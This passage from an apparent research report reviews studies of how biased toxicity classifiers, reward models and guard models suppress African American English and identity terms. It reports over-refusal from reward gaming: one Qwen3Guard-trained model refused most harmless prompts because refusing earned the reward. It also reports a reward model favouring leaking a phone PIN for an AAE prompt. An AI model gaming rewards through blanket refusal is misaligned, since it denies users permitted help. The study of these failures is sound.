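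False positives make up a larger share of flags as real abuse becomes rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of abusive texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are abusive, it flags 80 of them and 9 harmless texts, so about 10% of its flags are wrong. If detoxification reduces the abusive texts to 5 in 1,000, it flags 4 of them and about 10 harmless texts, so about 71% of its flags are wrong.

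The same effect may explain why identity terms were more common in flagged outputs (those that scored above 0.5) after filtering. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged outputs, compared with 0.7% of all its outputs. It appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs from the model trained with the strictest filter. The share of flagged outputs containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

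The share of flagged outputs containing "gay" could have risen even if the filtered model used the word no more often. Out of 1,000 flagged outputs from the unfiltered model, 41 would contain the word. If those 41 remained and the other 959 fell to about 95, the share would reach 30%. The higher share matters because a developer who kept trying to lower the score would be pushing the model away from a word that is often harmless, with much less real abuse left to remove.

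Welbl and colleagues also used the AAE and white-aligned tweets as prompts. Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of the AAE tweets, with or without filtering of the training data, but the raters did not find those continuations more toxic.

| Measure and model | AAE openings | White-aligned openings |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, unfiltered model | 72% | 59% |
| Perspective, filtered at 0.05 | 22% | 14% |
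| Human raters, unfiltered model | 0.11 (standard error 0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Human raters, filtered at 0.05 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

The Perspective rows give the chance that at least one continuation scores above 0.5, and the human rows give the average rating, where 0 is not toxic and 1 is toxic. The levels can't be compared between the two measures, but the differences between dialects are informative. Before filtering, the chance measured by Perspective was 1.2 times as high for AAE openings as for white-aligned ones. After filtering, it was 1.6 times as high, so a developer relying on Perspective would conclude that the filter worked less well for AAE.

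The human ratings cover only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, and the standard errors are large enough to hide a moderate difference. The raters also received no information about dialect, and in the experiment by Sap and colleagues, such raters called AAE tweets offensive more often than informed raters did. If the same tendency affected these ratings, it would have raised the AAE figures, so it probably doesn't explain the apparent equality.

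### Why a small loss gap does not show a small bias

A large loss gap for one group is evidence of harm, but a small one is weak evidence of safety. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that act while the model is writing. Suppose a model produces a text x with probability p(x), and a filter then accepts the text with probability c(x). Harmless-looking texts always pass, so for them c(x) is 1. Flagged texts pass with a small probability a, the minimum acceptance rate, which prevents the system from searching forever when every attempt gets flagged. After a rejection, the model tries again. The probability that the whole system produces x is

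p′(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the model might write. Since Z cannot exceed 1 and c(x) is never less than a, p′(x) is at least a × p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens N gives a limit on the new loss:

filtered loss ≤ original loss − (1/N) × ln a

With a minimum acceptance rate of 0.01 and a text of 100 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 0.046 per token, which increases perplexity by less than 5%. The limit is low because the filter accepts or rejects the text as a whole, and the effect on the loss is averaged over all its tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the maximum rise is 0.0046 per token.

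The bound holds however biased the classifier is. For example, a classifier might flag every text about female actors, a subject the original model wrote about in 10% of its 100-token texts. With an acceptance rate of 0.01 for flagged texts, the filtered system would write about female actors in only 0.11% of its texts, but the loss on those texts would rise by only 0.045 per token. A test based on loss would therefore show a slight change even though users would rarely see the subject.

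The team calculated upper limits on the loss gaps for a filter that keeps the best of four continuations. The limits were between 0.09 and 0.13 for all six groups of actors and Americans in the Wikipedia data. Even with such similar limits, the filter could suppress harmless text about some groups more than others.

Welbl and colleagues argue that filters on training data need the same caution. If a model matched its training data perfectly, filtering its output and training a new model on the accepted texts would be equivalent to filtering the original data. The new model would inherit both the bias and the small loss gap. However, the numerical bound does not apply to the filters in their experiment, which removed every document above the threshold. That is an acceptance rate of zero, and the bound grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Only a filter that let some flagged documents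 through at random would have such a guarantee. With these filters too, loss measures how well a model predicts text it is given, and gives little indication of which subjects the model will write about.

### Which documents filters remove

The C4 collection had already passed through a cruder filter before DeepMind used it. Its creators deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities, originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 without this filter to find out what it had removed.

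The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, which was 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. The team grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were mostly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law or politics.

Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist was more likely to delete pages containing terms for sexual orientation than pages containing any other identity terms they checked. In samples of deleted pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. They estimated that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but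 only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. They recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

In the DeepMind experiment, even the model trained without Perspective filtering learned from text that the word list had already filtered, and only 0.07% of its training documents were in AAE. The loss gaps therefore measure the additional effect of Perspective, and would miss whatever harm the word list had already done.

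The figures for dialect depend on an automatic detector that other researchers built from 60 million tweets and US census data, and that judges a text by its vocabulary. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked the detector's results on C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the detector rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the wrongly identified pages were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

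The detector becomes less reliable as it becomes more confident, so it is a poor basis for exact rates. The 42% figure applies to pages the detector labeled as AAE, which include rap lyrics. If the lyrics contain listed obscenities more often than ordinary AAE writing does, the true rate for ordinary AAE writing is below 42%. The DeepMind results on tweets are probably less affected, since the detector was built for tweets.

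Deas and colleagues used the same detector to estimate AAE's share of 12 open collections of training text. RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering, had the highest share, at 0.18% of documents. Dolma and RefinedWeb each had 0.12%, FineWeb 0.03% and the first version of RedPajama 0.007%. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages that served as a baseline, had 0.0009%. Given the detector's errors, the true shares of natural AAE are probably lower.

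Filtering does not seem to be the main reason that AAE is scarce. Without the word list, AAE would still have made up only 0.11% of C4's documents, instead of 0.07%. Deas and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice of sources may matter more, because everyday speech in AAE rarely appears on the web pages that developers collect.

Even so, filtering further reduces the already small share of AAE text. The team ran 16 automatic filters, some for toxicity and others for language or quality, on texts from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAE or white-aligned English. Thirteen gave the AAE texts lower average scores, which makes them more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that treated Wikipedia as an example of good text. The comparison shows a consistent tendency, but not how many documents each filter would delete at a developer's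 chosen threshold. It also relies on the range of detector scores where annotators had confirmed the fewest texts in C4.

A second test relied less on the detector because it included hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations among AAE speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. This suggests that many filters respond more to the vocabulary of particular genres than to the grammar of the dialect. However, the test had no matching texts in white-aligned English.

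The text left after filtering can also misrepresent the dialect. In C4, the word list lowered the frequency of every AAE grammatical feature that the team measured, some more than others. Leaving out a form of "be", as in "he at home", was the most common feature before filtering and became much less prominent afterwards. The annotators thought that 51% of the remaining texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from native speakers. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect in their marketing.

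Some of the text the list removed was worth removing. In the version of C4 without the list, the annotators rated more of the AAE texts as stereotypical or unsuitable for a model to imitate than in the version with it. But they agreed very little on these two questions, so this finding is weaker than the one about authorship.

### Filtering and the ability to recognise abuse

Filtering training data can also make a model worse at detecting toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text, some filtered with Perspective. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of abuse and tested how well it recognised new ones.

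On a version of C4 without the word list, filtering at a threshold of 0.3 kept 61% of the data. The chance that a model would continue a harmless opening with toxic text fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. The model also became worse at recognising abuse. Its AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.756 on a set of hateful sentences designed to defeat classifiers, but only from 0.911 to 0.902 on ToxiGen, which tests subtle abuse aimed at minority groups.

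The further training gave every model the same labelled examples, so those examples did not make up for what filtering had removed. Reversing the filter to remove the 8% of data with the lowest scores improved recognition on all four tests but made toxic continuations after harmless openings more common. Welbl and colleagues had found a smaller loss of recognition after filtering. A toxicity classifier built on their strictly filtered model scored 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model, on a measure combining false positives and misses, where 1 is perfect.

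A company that builds a guard model from a heavily filtered language model may therefore start at a disadvantage. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers preserve a model's ability to identify toxicity during initial training and discourage toxic writing later. They trained each model only once, so small differences between neighbouring thresholds may be due to chance.

They also found that filtering at the threshold of 0.3 lowered accuracy on questions unrelated to toxicity by an average of 2.7%. They note that the smaller amount of data could be responsible. But a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 raised average accuracy by 0.7%, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the drop.

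In the same experiments, Perspective was a better filter than the C4 word list despite its bias. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective kept 76% of the data, while the word list kept 79%. Both reduced recognition of abuse by an average of 1.8%, but Perspective reduced toxic writing by 35%, compared with 26% for the list.

### How strictly developers filter

The harm to particular groups depends heavily on the threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages collected in August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each filter would remove. They looked people up in Wikidata, a public database, to compare women and men from Western countries with those from formerly colonised countries and related minorities.

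With a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed 0.11% to 0.13% of mentions in every group, so the groups barely differed. A small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, which the developers of Dolma had used, removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. The word list from C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, the toxicity filters and word lists removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, so some of the gap reflects sexual content that a developer may have wanted to exclude.

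This test covers only people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, so it cannot detect the loss of a page that discusses gay people in general or is written in AAE. For the people it covers, the test suggests that a permissive threshold causes little of the damage that Welbl and colleagues found with very strict thresholds. Replacing one classifier with another also seems to change which text is removed, since profanity-check, another open classifier, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

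Recent projects that publish their methods mostly filter much less than the DeepMind experiment did. For example, filtering removed 5% or less of the documents in both Apertus and the 2026 Hindi collection. These totals don't show whose text the filters removed. A filter that removes 1% of a collection could still remove a large part of the text about a group that the collection rarely mentions.

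For most large models, outsiders cannot check even the total amount of text filtered out. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filters in general terms and release neither the code nor the results. They conclude that developers have shifted their attention from filtering training data to making models safer after training. Quality filters may now affect who appears in the data more than toxicity filters do. Two of the quality filters they tested removed between 11% and 45% of mentions of people, and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

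When developers work with unusual text, the classifier may be unreliable for the whole collection. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and it reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would have failed as well, because in one collection of old newspapers "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal.

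They instead trained Celadon on this kind of text and removed less. Mildly toxic passages stay in the collection with a content warning, and a language model rewrites the worst ones in a harmless form. Rewriting, unlike deletion, keeps a document's subject in the training data. But the choice of passages to rewrite still depends on the classifier, so after a false positive the language model can replace harmless text with its own version.

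## Steering and rewarding a model with a biased classifier

Developers can also apply a toxicity classifier to a model that has already learned from unfiltered text. They can train the model further on text the classifier approves, use the classifier to guide the model's choice of each word, or reward the model for replies with low toxicity scores. These methods change the probabilities of individual words and sentences, so the classifier's errors affect the model's writing more directly than when the classifier only decides which documents to keep in the training data.

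### How the score reaches the model

Further training is the simplest method. In domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), the developer continues training a model only on text the classifier rates as non-toxic, so the model gradually becomes less likely to produce other kinds of text. If the approved text contains little AAE or few mentions of gay people, the model becomes less likely to produce those as well as abuse.

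Guidance leaves the model's weights as they are and acts each time the model picks a word. PPLM, which Welbl and colleagues also tried, adjusts the model's internal state using a small classifier that reads that state. GeDi uses a second, smaller language model that can predict the next word of either a toxic or a non-toxic text. Bayes' rule turns those two predictions into the probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues with a given word. GeDi then reweights the main model's probabilities:

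new p(word) ∝ p(word) × P(non-toxic | text so far, word)^ω

The sign ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. The developer chooses the strength ω, and at ω = 0 nothing changes. DExperts works similarly with two extra models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. A word becomes likelier if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

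In reinforcement learning, the classifier's score for a whole reply serves as the reward. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, and r is the reward, which is higher for less toxic replies. π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original model and the changed model give the reply. The second term penalizes the changed model for drifting away from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. When the team removed the penalty, GPT-2 began to write strings such as "cour cour cour", which are useless but not toxic.

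This objective has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state in an equivalent form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training only approximates this solution, but it shows what the reward pushes the model towards.

### A fixed penalty on one word

Suppose a model is asked about a neighbour and gives one of two harmless answers with equal probability. A biased classifier lowers the reward by 0.2 whenever the word "gay" appears, and β is 0.1.

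| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Original probability × exp(reward / β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He is a retired teacher." | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 88.1% |
| "He is a gay teacher." | 50% | −0.2 | 0.068 | 11.9% |

The penalty cuts the weight of every sentence containing the word to about 14% of what it was, however friendly the rest of the sentence is. If the developer halves β to 0.05, the second answer falls to 1.8%.

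Thresholds give no protection when a model is steered or rewarded using the toxicity score itself. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a harmless sentence a score of 0.2. That is well below the usual cut-offs, so a moderator would never see the sentence flagged, but the reward still falls by 0.2. An error too small to count as a false positive therefore changes what the model writes. As with filters on a model's output, the change would be barely visible in the loss.

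A training method called Causally Fair Language (CFL) tries to reduce such penalties by estimating each word's causal effect on toxicity.

### What steering did to GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured the damage from four detoxification methods on a medium-sized GPT-2. The methods were DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments. To keep the labels relatively clear-cut, the team left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic.

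Xu and colleagues tested the models on tweets. For dialect, they used pairs from an earlier project, which had collected tweets in AAE and had people rewrite them in white-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing at least one of 26 words for minorities, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Mexican". They used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the sets that were meant to be harmless. Because Perspective often mistakes harmless uses of identity terms for toxicity, this step probably removed some of the tweets that the steered model would have handled worst.

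PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. These figures correspond to loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46. DAPT and GeDi also raised perplexity more on African American English and on mentions of minorities than on white-aligned English.

Some of the increase comes from the change of medium, because the methods learned from website comments but were tested on tweets. This cannot easily explain the difference between dialects, since both halves of each pair were tweets with the same content. The comparison for identity terms is less tightly controlled, because those tweets came from a separate search and may have differed from the white-aligned ones in subject as well as vocabulary.

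Xu and colleagues give no separate perplexity for output filtering because it acts only after the model has written its text. Filtering can still change which texts a user sees, so they also asked people to judge the writing. They gave each model the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets and had it add 30 tokens to each. Three online workers compared each continuation with one by the original GPT-2 and chose which was less toxic, more fluent, more relevant to the opening and closer to it in style.

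All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered the quality of the text. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant than the original model's, and every method except DAPT made the writing less fluent. Quality was consistently lower after AAE openings. Relevance dropped the most, with annotators choosing GeDi's text only half as often after AAE openings as after white-aligned ones. One pair of openings described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

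GPT-2 was already worse at AAE before steering, but the workers compared each steered model with the unsteered one on the same opening, so the extra drop measures the effect of steering. However, the sample of 100 openings is small, and ordinary online workers may not judge fluency in AAE well.

The team attributes the damage to the training labels, which mark AAE and mentions of minorities as toxic too often. This is an inference, because they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Four quite different methods using the same labels all did the same kind of damage, which supports the inference. Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with Perspective, and this also harmed predictions of AAE more than those of white-aligned English.

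One deployed chatbot had a similar fault. Xu and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft's Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Why stronger steering widened the gap

Xu and colleagues then varied the steering strength ω in GeDi. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high.

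The gap grew so fast because GeDi's formula raises the second model's probability to the power ω. Suppose that model gives a typical word in a white-aligned tweet a 0.9 probability of being non-toxic, and a typical word in an AAE tweet 0.5. With ω = 1, steering favours the white-aligned word by a factor of 1.8. With ω = 5, the factor is 1.8⁵, or about 19. Perplexity reflects the average word, so if the rescaling is similar for both tweets, the ratio between their perplexities grows by the same factor. The steered model's bias therefore grows exponentially with ω, even though the classifier's bias stays constant.

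GeDi's default strength, ω, was 30, which made perplexities nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison. In reinforcement learning, lowering β has the same effect as raising ω because both scale up the exponent. With DAPT, longer training on the approved text makes the model forget more of what that text lacks.

When developers strengthen steering to remove the remaining abuse, they also amplify the effect of the classifier's mistakes. The method cannot distinguish abuse from those mistakes because it receives only a toxicity score.

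### Rewards from classifiers and guard models

Faal and colleagues tried to solve this by improving the classifier before using it as a reward. They trained BERT on 1.8 million Jigsaw comments to predict both toxicity and which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations a comment mentioned. They added the extra tasks to help the classifier separate identity from abuse. Its score on a measure that combines false positives and misses rose from 0.77 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

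With this reward, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective fell from 70% to 4% after toxic openings and from 23% to 0.5% after harmless ones. Perplexity fell from 83 to 78 for openings about African Americans but rose from 71 to 95 for openings about religion. Before training, openings about Asian Americans and European Americans both led to toxic continuations 37% of the time. Afterwards the rate was 3.4% for Asian Americans and 1.8% for European Americans, although false positives may account for much of what was still scored as toxic.

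The overall results are good, but they do not establish that the less biased classifier caused them. Faal and colleagues did not report the classifier's false positives for each group. They also did not isolate the effect of the extra tasks by training a second language model with the simpler classifier as its reward.

More recent projects use guard models in the same role. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used its own guard model to train a model with 4 billion parameters. A reply received a reward of 1 if the guard model classified both the reasoning and the answer as safe, and 0 if it classified either as unsafe or "controversial". When the trained model answered without visible reasoning, the share of replies that a larger Qwen model classified as safe was 99.7%, up from 47.5% before training, but the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%.

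The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. Refusing was the easiest way to earn the reward. The team then added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals, which cut refusals to 5.3%, while the larger model still rated 86.5% of replies safe.

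These results do not separate prompts by the group they mention. A guard model that wrongly flagged harmless answers about one group would push the trained model toward refusing questions about that group, and a general penalty on refusals might only partly offset this. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit that includes Qwen3Guard, found that filters and guard models flag some mentions of Black women and queer people that annotators would keep. Other developers have also used Qwen3Guard's verdicts in their rewards, as in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026).

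### Reward models trained on people's choices

Much of the reward in current training comes from models that learn what people prefer in general. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with an added output for the score, then learns to give the chosen reply a higher score. A common training rule assumes that

P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

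A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the trained model. Suppose two replies are equally helpful, but raters choose the one in mainstream English over the one in African American English (AAE) 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the mainstream reply a reward 0.41 higher. If the original model wrote both equally often and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, the optimal model writes the mainstream version 98% of the time.

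Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses that raters have compared, so the raters' choices still shape the model.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 such models for bias against AAE. They used 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of prompts with a better and a worse reply, after removing those about programming. They translated the examples into AAE with one set of rules for grammar and another for spelling. AAE speakers had checked both sets in earlier research, and rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

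Accuracy on this test is how often a reward model gives the better reply the higher score. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was a request in mainstream English for the PIN of a partner's phone, but it favoured the reply "1234" when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?" For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model favoured a sympathetic answer in mainstream English but a flat refusal in AAE.

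The team also compared how the models scored the same reply in each dialect. All 17 scored the mainstream version higher, including when the prompt was in AAE. Training on these rewards would therefore steer replies to AAE speakers towards mainstream English.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than that for lower accuracy, because the models may have been giving awkward translations lower scores. When Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these pairs began as AAE tweets that people had rewritten in mainstream English. If the models generally scored rewritten text lower, the two tests would give opposite results, as they roughly did. The human-written pairs also had no prompts and looked little like chatbot replies, so this second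 test is inconclusive too.

It is also unclear whether answering AAE in mainstream English is a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Unlike leaking a PIN, which is wrong in any dialect, replying in mainstream English may be right or wrong depending on what the user wants.

### Results from 2026

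In newer tests, dialect still affects rewards, but less consistently. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in AAE and standard English, each followed by the same correct answer. The dialect significantly changed the reward in eight of them, though all the effects were small. The direction depended on the subject. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while planning problems scored higher in AAE.

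Elle also scored single words on their own, and words found only in dialect texts earned higher rewards than words found only in standard English. The fixed penalty on a word in the earlier example therefore describes these models' response to dialect poorly. The findings do not contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because Elle changed only the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues also changed the dialect of the reply.

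Fully trained language models still tend towards mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured standard continuations even after text in AAE. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in the dialect used too few of its grammatical features. Neither result establishes that rewards are the cause, because the scarcity of AAE in pretraining text could also explain them.

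A reward model can do well on a standard benchmark and still have some kinds of bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and similar systems. For race and religion, the leading ones gave higher scores to sentences that contradicted stereotypes, but for gender and professions they gave higher scores to sentences that repeated them. The average bias across all four categories was near zero, which hid both tendencies. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37).

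### Tracing a bias to its source

When a developer rewards a model with Perspective's scores, others can test Perspective for bias by running it on the texts the model avoids and checking whether it rates them as toxic. With a reward model trained on its own raters' judgments, there is no separate classifier to test, and the public often knows little about who the raters were. Either source could produce the same bias against AAE, so finding that bias in a finished model does not identify its cause.

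The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in the classifier used for the reward. The comparison could include words that Perspective misjudges but human raters probably would not, such as "spiccato". If a model rewarded with Perspective's scores avoided such words and the other model did not, the classifier would be the likely cause.

To test for the raters' influence, a developer could keep the replies and the starting model fixed and have different people choose between the replies. This would extend the experiment in which Sap and colleagues told some workers a tweet's likely dialect. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training method that accounts for different communities' preferences improves reward models for minority groups by up to 7 points. The groups were mostly national, so the result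 supports the general point about raters but does not measure bias against AAE.

Replacing people with AI raters would not avoid the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated AAE texts as more toxic than standard English. The average difference in toxicity ratings was small (0.09), but the difference in ratings of how professional the texts sounded was 0.77. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to mark down AAE as unprofessional, which a test for toxicity alone would miss.

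Bias can also come from the starting model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. When scoring answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "Freedom", while Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "Love". The difference shrank with more preference data, but offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The experiment did not cover dialect or identity terms, but the same design would work for them.

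Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAE in preference data could also explain the lower accuracy in that dialect. A reward model could then score AAE replies inaccurately even if its raters had no prejudice. More AAE examples would help in that case, but not if the raters marked the dialect down.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The model failed to answer 7.5 percentage points more often when users introduced themselves as Black than when they introduced themselves as white. The gap almost disappeared when users wrote the instruction in AAE and did not state their race. Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit identity terms. That would fit a penalty learned from a biased classifier, but the cause is hard to trace from outside the model.

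But 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than explicit refusals on safety grounds. Failures were also rare when users wrote in standard English and gave no personal details, so the statement of race seems to matter more than dialect. The other model in the study, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. Without access to Gemma's rewards and training data, Haq and Saldías could not tell whether a classifier, the raters or the original training text caused the failures.

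## Guard models and moderation services around a deployed model

A classifier that screens a deployed model's inputs and outputs affects users directly but leaves the model unchanged. Its errors are easier to trace than those a model learns in training, because a developer can turn the classifier off and run the same prompt again.

Even if a model treats two groups equally, a biased filter can make the product unfair. Suppose a model answers harmless questions about groups A and B equally well. The developer filters its answers with the classifier from the invented table near the beginning, which flags 5% of harmless texts about group A and 20% of those about group B. People asking about group B lose good answers four times as often, and retraining the model wouldn't help. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*,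 note that human moderators can review flagged posts on a website, whereas a filter on a generative system removes text automatically before the user sees it.

### Screening both the question and the answer

If a developer screens both the question and the answer, a harmless exchange has to pass twice. When the two screens make their errors independently, the chance of a wrongful block is

P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂)

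where f₁ and f₂ are the false positive rates for questions and answers. The table applies this to the invented classifier. For abuse, it assumes that both the question and the answer are abusive, so the exchange gets through only if both screens miss it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchange blocked, one screen | 5% | 20% |
| Harmless exchange blocked, two screens | 9.8% | 36% |
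| At least one block in five harmless exchanges, two screens | 40% | 89% |
| Abusive exchange missed, one screen | 20% | 40% |
| Abusive exchange missed, two screens | 4% | 16% |

The second screen catches much more abuse, but it widens the gap in wrongful blocks from 15 to 26 percentage points. It also protects group A more than group B. The classifier misses twice as much abuse about group B as about group A with one screen, and four times as much with two.

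Real errors are rarely independent. A classifier that reacts to the word "gay" will often flag both a question containing the word and the answer that repeats it. Group B's rate would stay at 20% if the two screens' false positives always coincided and rise to 40% if they never did. Two different products probably share fewer mistakes than one product used twice, so pairing them should catch more abuse but also block more harmless exchanges. The published error rates of each screen don't determine the combined rate, so a developer has to measure it by running harmless conversations through the whole system.

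### Audits of commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five moderation services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The audit used four collections of labelled texts, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The table gives results for Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

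| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

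Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate. On ToxiGen, whose partly machine-written sentences rarely contain slurs, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. The good results on Civil Comments may overstate how well some services work, because Jigsaw both published that collection and built Perspective. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, who had earlier audited four services in *Watching the Watchers*, suspected that Amazon had trained its service on the same data.

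Google's service had the worst result for a single group. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of which were hateful and half harmless. Its pinned AUC for this group was 0.49, so its scores separated hateful sentences from harmless ones no better than chance. Its false positive rate reached 99% on some of ToxiGen's groups. The service also scores texts for subjects such as religion and health, which are not forms of abuse, but the high false positive rates persisted when the team tried different sets of categories.

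Hartmann and colleagues found that, across the services, moderation too often flagged harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. They suggest that the training data contain too few examples of hate against these last three groups, which would make the misses another effect of a skewed sample.

The team replaced 34 identity terms with majority counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian", to separate the effect of the term from the rest of the sentence. A copy of a text with only one feature changed is called a counterfactual text. The team compared 25,738 pairs built from the templates by Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 pairs from real posts. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight", a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1.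 OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall, and most services scored Latino terms slightly lower than their white counterparts.

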